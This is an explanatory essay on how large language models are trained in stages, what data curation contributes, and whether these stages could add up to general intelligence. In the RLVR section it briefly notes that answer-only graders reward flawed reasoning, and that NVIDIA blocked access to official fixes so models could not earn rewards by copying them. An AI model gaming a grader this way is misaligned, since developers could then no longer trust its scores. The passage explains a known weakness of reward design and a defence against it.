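# Can Successive Training Stages Add Up to Artificial General Intelligence?

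## What are the stages of training, and what is claimed for them?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors build these models in stages. They train a network on trillions of words of general text, train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, and then give it practice tasks and reinforce the responses that succeed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some researchers expect that improving these stages and adding new ones will produce AGI. Others think the method lacks something that no further stage of the same kind can supply.

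### One model from raw text to finished product

Most developers keep their training data secret, but the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training. The larger model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by commercial standards, but it went through the same kinds of stage as the big models. A school maths question can serve as an example throughout: how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly? Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, adding 1 to each exponent and multiplying the results gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

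The work starts with data curation, which means selecting, cleaning and mixing the text. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English removed about 85% of them. The team then removed duplicates, which are common because the same page turns up in successive crawls and on copycat sites. This cut the collection from about 39 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted the remainder into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different blends, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the blend, and used it to find the best one. That blend heavily favoured science, mathematics and software. The highest-quality pages could appear up to seven times in the training data.

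At this stage, the question about 360 takes the form of a web page, such as a lesson on prime factors. Many such pages came from FineMath, a subset of Common Crawl selected for teaching mathematics and reprocessed to keep the notation intact. Models read and write text in tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, a digit or two, or punctuation marks. The team had 34 billion tokens of FineMath and trained on 152 billion, so the average page was used four or five times. The whole training mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens.

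In pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow, averaged over the text:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. Suppose the page reads "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5" and the network has reached the last multiplication sign. If it gives "5" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that point is 0.69. If it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An optimiser shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. The same average on text the model has not seen is called log-perplexity. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so a page that factorises 360 wrongly affects the parameters just as a correct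 one does. This is one reason developers spend so much effort on curation.

The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the question about 360, it may answer it or write four more questions in the same style, because exercise sheets list similar questions one after another.

Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and about a fifth of them were synthetic mathematics. The team used Qwen3, another developer's model, to rewrite the best of the FineMath pages. It also generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 practice problems from the MATH benchmark, with solutions in Python code and conversations discussing them. The mix also included thinking traces, which are long transcripts of a stronger model reasoning its way to an answer. About a third of the mix was still ordinary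 web pages and scientific papers, to stop the model drifting too far from its earlier training. Maths scores rose sharply. A short extra stage then increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

Everything after that is post-training, where the objective changes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later stages of Olmo 3's predecessor at small scale, lists the objectives side by side. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains on requests paired with good responses. The question about 360, for example, appears as a user's message followed by a good solution. The loss is still next-token loss, but it is computed only on the response tokens. After this stage, the model answers questions, whereas before it would have continued writing them.

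Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, such as one that multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24 and one that adds the exponents to get 6. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in both Olmo generations, the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the model it started from. The rerun averaged this over the length of each response so that length alone gave no advantage. Pairs suit qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as tone or helpfulness.

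In the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at the question instead of imitating a given response, and a program checks whether each ends in 24. Each attempt receives a reward, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which documents a much larger open model, reports 16 attempts per task. If four of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores. In the Olmo rerun, a penalty also kept the model near its starting point. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An attempt that reaches 24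 by bad reasoning still receives the full reward, because the program checks only the final answer.

An RL environment consists of a task, its tools, and its grader. For the divisor question, it is just a line of text and a checker. Software environments are far more elaborate. One of NVIDIA's gives the model a code repository and up to 200 turns to fix a fault, then runs hidden tests. NVIDIA deleted each repository's later history and blocked downloads so that the model couldn't earn the reward by copying the official fix.

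### Where the borders blur

Mid-training has the least settled meaning of these terms. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, define it as a stage between general pretraining and post-training, intermediate in data and computing. It keeps "the same next-token prediction objective" but uses curated blends of data to strengthen chosen skills while preserving general ones. On that definition, mid-training differs from pretraining in its data and from post-training in its objective. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters the last one left, and counts any intermediate phase as mid-training. Each phase's dataset is expected to be smaller than the last: |D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_target|. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe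 the stage as several "annealing-style phases" in which developers improve the data while adjusting the size of each parameter update.

Developers follow none of these strictly. Tu and colleagues note that Microsoft's phi-3.5 report uses "mid-training" for adding languages and long documents, while the OLMo 2 report uses it for a change of data mix as the updates shrink. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, finds the boundary with continued pretraining "somewhat blurry". Continued pretraining usually means specialising a finished model, often someone else's, as the software company Cursor did when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) moves reinforcement learning into the middle stage, which breaks the rule about the objective. Pretraining can also include material from later stages. Text in the style of supervised fine-tuning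 makes up about 15% of the mix in Nemotron 3 Ultra's first pretraining phase and 17% in its second. The term "base model" varies too. Strictly, it means the model as pretraining leaves it, but Ettinger and colleagues use it for the model after mid-training and the long-text stage.

A model that enters reinforcement learning today has usually already been trained on many worked solutions, whatever its developer called the earlier stage. This matters for any argument that attributes an ability to a single stage.

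### How the stages were added

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made next-token prediction on a large body of text the dominant method, and it received almost no other training. Users got answers by writing a prompt whose natural continuation was the answer. Instruction tuning came next. In 2021 Google researchers rewrote existing datasets as written instructions in a collection called FLAN, parts of which are still in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in March 2022. It used what *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) calls the canonical three steps: fine-tuning on human demonstrations, training a second network (a reward model) to score responses as people would, and using reinforcement learning to improve that score.

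Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, traces the word "post-training" to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said at the time that the process improved factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, a more modest claim than those that came later. The term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025).

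Reinforcement learning became central to training with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without fine-tuning it first, then used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour in the full model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes 2025 as the year the whole industry rebuilt its training around reasoning.

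By then outside firms were selling environments to the laboratories. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes "an entire supply chain" of companies whose environments teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He calls this "mid-training", another use of the term. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published in January 2026, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to growing computing budgets for reinforcement learning. Training recipes then split into separate branches. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as software, search and office work, and used them as teachers for a single final model.

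Building the base model took over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, but post-training may take a much larger share at OpenAI and Anthropic. A SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert reproduces shows pretraining falling from 67% of the two companies' combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for recent quarters are projections, and a stage's share of computing doesn't measure how much it contributes.

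### What "general" can mean

Whether stages can add up to AGI depends on which of several meanings the word carries, and at least three are in use.

By one definition, a system is general if it passes a broad enough set of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but like GPT-4 it earned none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

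A second meaning of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a system that does most professions as well as a typical person from one that automates almost all remote cognitive work and is compared with experts. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the route depends on whether the definition requires AI to match people or exceed them, and at all, most or some tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system could reach 100% on it and still replace few workers.

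The third meaning concerns learning. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. A general system in this sense could start any new job and get good at it as a person does. Skills built in beforehand, however many, do not by themselves raise a system's score on this measure.

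*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all three. It objects that the economic definition, by its own wording, covers only a subset of tasks, and that Chollet himself calls human cognition "general" only in a limited sense. The objection gives some reason to avoid the word "general", but less reason to drop the question, because people clearly learn new jobs and one can ask whether a machine does too.

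Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper assessed this claim under several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under psychometric or skill-acquisition definitions, and it remained undecided under economic ones for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a great deal since, but the verdicts differed on the same evidence.

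### Three claims about the stages

The boldest position, the last-step claim, is that perfecting one identified stage would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. In the claim's current form, that stage is reinforcement learning. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the laboratories' main research bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, in the expectation that general problem-solving will result. Supporters point out that scaling up language models solved research problems in language processing that once looked fundamental, and they expect the present weaknesses to be overcome in the same way. They also argue that even if a model needs far more examples than a person to learn something, it has to learn it only once for billions of uses. And if a model can keep six months of a job's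 history in context, they say, it may not need to change its parameters to learn the job.

Patel doubts that this will suffice. In Patel's account, models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though the outcome of an online purchase is easy to check, partly because nobody can send a thousand copies of an agent through the same real checkout. Developers can build replicas of websites, and AI may soon build them cheaply, but nobody can build a replica of an election campaign or a ten-year business. The claim that this stage is the last step would therefore weaken if adding environments raised scores in the fields they cover but did little in fields that cannot be simulated. It would also weaken if yet another stage were needed. Developers have kept adding stages after each earlier one succeeded, which mildly supports the doubters, though the earlier stages would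 also have been insufficient if this one turned out to be the last.

The accumulation claim is that many separate improvements, in data, mid-training, environments, memory tools and the rest, will add up to AGI without a decisive step. Lambert argues along these lines in Interconnects, calling continual learning (learning lastingly from experience while in use) "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and expected better handling of a user's information to produce something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027. It would count against the claim if an ability stayed near zero while those around it improved, as long-term memory storage did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or if gains in some abilities were cancelled by losses in others. Ettinger and colleagues saw a little of this cancelling when they shifted the mid-training mix towards mathematics, code and reasoning. The maths score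 reached 60.8, against 57.3 for the final mix, but the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions fell from 77.4 to 69.6. The final mix kept most of both, so the conflict was limited.

The automation claim could be true even if the other two are false. On this view, training stages need only produce an AI good enough at AI research to find whatever is still missing, possibly including a way of learning unrelated to the present stages. AI research suits this approach better than most work does, because much of it is code and many experiments return a score. Evidence against the claim would include a system that is excellent at improving existing methods but unable to originate new ones, or a finding that computing power and real-world data limit progress more than a shortage of researchers does.

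Each of the three claims can be judged under each meaning of "general". The case for accumulation looks strongest under broad tests, because developers can train for each of the ten abilities. It is harder to make for economic work, where tasks are too numerous and too specific to particular workplaces to list, so skills have to carry over to jobs nobody trained for. Under Chollet's measure, adding skills one at a time helps only if it also lets the system learn the next skill more efficiently.

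## How much of AI progress has come from better training data?

Better public datasets cut the computation needed to reach a given test score about twelvefold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs cut it about fourfold. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published these figures in September 2026 after training small models with datasets and designs from different years. The result favours the accumulation claim, since most data work consists of many modest improvements. But a system that improves mainly when people prepare better material for it may lack some general ability to learn. There are also reasons to think the largest models gain less from careful data selection than these small ones did.

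### From web page to training text

Curation starts with a program that extracts the article from the HTML of each crawled page and drops the menus, adverts and cookie notices around it. DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing training sets, did this for all of Common Crawl up to 2023 and obtained 240 trillion tokens.

Some pipelines deduplicate the data next, and others do it later. Software finds exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each document, and near copies by checking how many short word sequences two documents share. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that even aggressive deduplication misses some duplicates, including paraphrased templates and pages that give the same information in other words.

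Simple rules then remove pages that are unlikely to be useful prose. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several common filters to a sample of DCLM's collection and measured how much text each left.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
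| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The quality classifier in the last row is a small model trained on examples of good and ordinary text. It scores every page by how closely it resembles the text its makers chose as good. Some newer classifiers are instead trained to recognise text similar to data that has already been found to improve a model's performance. UltraFineWeb, a public dataset from 2025, follows this approach.

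Developers also decide how much each source contributes. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, express the consequence for a scarce source in one line:

r = h · D_total / D_target

Here h is the source's share of the mix, D_total is the number of training tokens, D_target is the number of distinct tokens in the source, and r is the number of times the model trains on each of them. If a source has 50 million tokens of German and makes up 5% of a 10-billion-token run, the model trains on the German text ten times.

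Finally, developers can have a model write additional text. The model may rephrase existing pages, write textbook-style lessons, or produce problems with solutions, as Olmo 3's developers did for mathematics.

### Testing data and model design separately

Datasets and model designs usually improve together, so Patel and Han varied them one at a time. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb. They trained models from scratch on the combinations, for example using the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data.

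Patel and Han used training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. By a standard approximation, a run with N parameters and D tokens takes 6ND FLOPs. At each budget, they tried several divisions between parameters and tokens and kept the best. They ranked the finished models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Ranking them by next-token loss wouldn't have worked, because each model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

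At the largest compute budget, the data improvements raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the model improvements raised it 3.7-fold. Suppose the 2019 recipe needs 10¹⁹ FLOPs to reach a certain score on 2019 data. With 2025 data, the same recipe would need about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The 2025 recipe would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs with 2019 data.

Patel and Han directly measured the saving from changing both the data and the recipe. They found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, with an error range of roughly 11 to 20. Even the top of that range is well below the 44-fold saving suggested by multiplying the two separate gains. On these numbers, a developer who already had the 2025 data saved only a little more by adopting the 2025 recipe.

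Patel and Han nonetheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset. These effects explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% or so reflects noise and cases where a recipe suits a particular dataset. Both results can be true, because gains in test scores can add up even if the corresponding compute savings don't multiply.

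The choice of test affects the result a good deal. The Pile, a dataset drawn from 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to OLMES, a test in ordinary English prose on which knowledge of patents or code adds little to the score. They expect a test of coding or problem-solving to favor quite different data. They also used only public datasets, most of them selected from Common Crawl, and did not test synthetic or expert-written text.

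Their main reservation is that the experiment may understate the value of model research. Much of that research went into making larger runs possible, by keeping training stable, fitting more into memory and keeping huge numbers of chips busy. A change that prevents a frontier run from collapsing may do nothing for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the experiment's biggest budget, which would have been stable anyway. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 50 million times that budget.

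### Why large models may need less filtering

A small model has little capacity, so the capacity it uses to predict spam is unavailable for anything else. A large model may have room for both. To test this, Mohri and colleagues applied the five filters in the table separately to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, often for many passes, then scored them on three separate collections of cleaner text. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to score better when trained on the unfiltered sample than when trained on four of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave better scores than training on any of the five filtered versions.

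They then deliberately added junk, in the form of extra web pages with their words in random order. This improved the 330-million-parameter model in most of the amounts tried, once it had trained for long enough. They attribute this to related words staying close together, as "France" and "Paris" do when "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled. They also analyse a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If the model has at least as many internal dimensions as tasks, it can keep the tasks separate, and useless tasks do no harm. With fewer dimensions, the tasks compete and errors rise.

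False statements are a different problem, because a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads that often enough. But in a small check across four academic subjects, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

No developer has reached the scale at which filtering the whole web stops helping. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on DCLM's full 240 trillion tokens would give better results than training on the RefinedWeb selection at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite. Below that point, the best filter seems to become gradually less strict as compute budgets grow. In the Apple experiments by Sedova and colleagues, the top 5% of pages by quality worked best for runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, after which the top 10% worked better. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*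 (2026) reports that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text, with an intermediate filter probably better than either. At least the part of the twelvefold gain that came from discarding text may therefore disappear at the frontier.

### Other estimates of where the gains came from

The research group Epoch AI has approached the question from the other direction, asking what could explain how fast efficiency has improved. Its article *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given capability falls. Most are several-fold a year, with error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year. That would make a million-fold improvement over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to new algorithms when the two models'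 designs are so similar. The article suggests that better data and a few algorithms that work better at large scale both contributed.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) observed that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributed the improvement to data chosen or written to match the skills that developers test, and proposed checking this by training models on every combination of old and new recipes and datasets. Millidge argued from experience in the field, and Patel and Han's experiment has since added some measurements. Because these gains come from adding suitable text, they may hold up better in large models than gains from filtering.

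The evidence for scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed individual innovations from small models, they found that most had improved efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together less than tenfold. Moving from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about 8-fold at one level of performance, 29-fold at a higher one, and, by extrapolation, about 350-fold at 2023 budgets. The extrapolation is a long one, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters. Dividing computing better between parameters and data gave another 3.7-fold gain. Altogether, the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold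 gain, leaving a factor of 6.5 that might include better data.

These results conflict less with Patel and Han's than they appear to. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the biggest gain Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues, for their part, did not vary the dataset. They took their figure for data from the literature, where most web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though DCLM's developers claim a factor of ten for theirs. Epoch AI adds that models kept improving during a year when training budgets grew little, which favours data as an explanation because algorithms whose benefits grow with scale can't easily account for it.

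All of these gains are small compared with the growth in training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the training compute of the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the gains from shared technical progress or from any company's private methods. But some of that growth is also growth in data. A training run takes 6ND operations, so a larger compute budget usually means more tokens (D) as well as more parameters (N). Studies of this kind count the extra text as compute and only the better text as data. None of these studies explains the most recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

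### How much text is left

If data has driven much of the progress, ordinary engineering might continue that progress for years, provided there is enough text. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet. Strict filtering reduces DCLM's 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. A model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens by the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* states that developers have exhausted the high-quality public text and now have to repeat it.

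Repetition helps up to a point. An influential 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over a dataset are worth nearly as much as fresh text. Sedova and colleagues use a formula from that work for the value of a source after r passes, measured in fresh tokens:

D_target · (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose value. If r₁ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 passes of fresh text, twenty would be worth 9.5, and the maximum from any number of passes would be 11. In their experiments, models improved when trained on a scarce source 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mix was fresh, because the fresh text delayed overfitting (memorising the examples at the expense of performance on new text).

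Later work has raised the limit further. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the four-pass figure rises with the training budget per parameter. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gets more out of repeated text by using smaller batches and packing the documents into new sequences on every pass. Looser filters would add much more text, since strict ones discard nearly fifty times as much as they keep, but only developers with enough computing power could use it.

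Synthetic data could in principle remove the limit. There is good evidence that it helps a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a model called DistilBERT learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the computing BERT had needed. But BERT had to be trained first, and such accounts usually leave out the computing that took. A developer that already has the best model has no stronger model to copy.

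That developer needs some other source of information, such as a checker. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a form of synthetic data generation, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. The method works only where attempts can be checked, but it can yield solutions that no person has written down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning already produces data of superhuman quality, and that data shortages will slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

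Patel and Han know of no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail for ordinary text, but they leave open whether expanding a small, excellent dataset with synthetic data helps more than simply repeating it. If expansion adds little, they expect pretraining progress to stall, because filtering the same web pages more carefully can only improve the data so much.

### Learning from far less

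People learn from much less text than models do. Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, between 50,000 and about a million times as many. Patel concludes that sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent, may have hardly improved in recent years, and that developers have mainly widened and improved the data. Millidge similarly takes the heavy spending on expert-written examples as a sign that the models lack "the critical core of learning".

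One common reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied a good learning procedure, but the genome is too small to store the learned connections.

Others point out that larger models need less data, and the brain, with around 100 trillion synapses, is larger than any current model. The scaling formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives a way to test this:

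loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term is the error that no model can remove, the second falls as parameters are added, and the third falls with more data. When a developer splits a budget optimally between parameters and data, the fitted exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) make the data term about 55% of the removable loss. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could make up all of the removable loss without changing the total. That model could reach the same loss with about 8.5 times less data, a factor of (1/0.55)^(1/0.28). Patel rounds this to ten, which is still thousands of times too small to close the gap. The formula describes current models reading each token once, so it can't rule out a better training method, but it is evidence against closing the gap through size alone.

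The best opposing case is *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which argues that most comparisons set an experienced person against a blank network. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and how people behave. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised familiar objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key. Completion time rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Children also learn words alongside sight, sound and touch, and the post estimates that this combined stream could match or exceed a frontier model's training data.

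Patel puts the sensory stream far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and observes that people born blind or deaf grow up just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes makes the same observation in a comment on the post and proposes a fairer version of the driving test. He argues that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could train for the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The post's author replies that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of a known method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. They still disagree about how unfamiliar those ideas will be. The author expects them to resemble present methods and to need more computing, while Byrnes thinks the brain works quite differently.

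How much it matters that models need thousands of times more experience than a person depends on the definition of "general." Under Chollet's definition, it is close to a direct failure. Under the economic definition, it may be only an expense, since a model has to learn a skill only once to use it billions of times. Patel still expects many jobs to keep producing problems too unlike the training data for models to handle, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

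## How much can post-training add to a given base model?

Post-training has made models much more capable even when their base models hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 come from base models that predict text about equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on a broad capability index, which is more than a year of progress at the usual pace. Among models with downloadable weights, about half the recent pace of improvement seems to come from something other than better next-token prediction. It is less clear how long a developer can keep improving one base model this way, because the gains from reinforcement learning tend to level off and each further step requires more resources than the last.

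### What log-perplexity measures

To see what post-training adds, researchers first need to measure the base model alone. They usually use log-perplexity, the average next-token loss on unseen text.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate perplexity using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "really", then 0.4 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, 2.07, is the log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 7.9. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among about eight equally likely tokens.

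In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Every model was tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. The table gives the main figures, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Its last two columns convert them into perplexity and the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

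| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small differences on this scale go with large differences in what the finished products can do. Only 0.08 separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4.

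Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers apply after pretraining are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. If this is right, log-perplexity should track capability fairly closely, but it didn't at OpenAI for almost three years.

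### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's base models differed little between GPT-4 (early 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). GPT-5.2 was nonetheless a far more capable product. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model.

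GPT-4o and o3 show the effect most clearly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, which computes the index, has estimated that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gain equals about sixteen months of progress at the frontier. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

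Part of that gain comes from the model writing more before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both wrote the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which reinforcement learning had taught it to use productively. Post-training does give a model the ability to benefit from long reasoning, but users pay for that reasoning with every question, while a better base model is a one-time cost to the developer.

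OpenAI's measure excludes all of this by design. According to Overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. In the test, the model makes one immediate prediction after another, with no chance to think in between.

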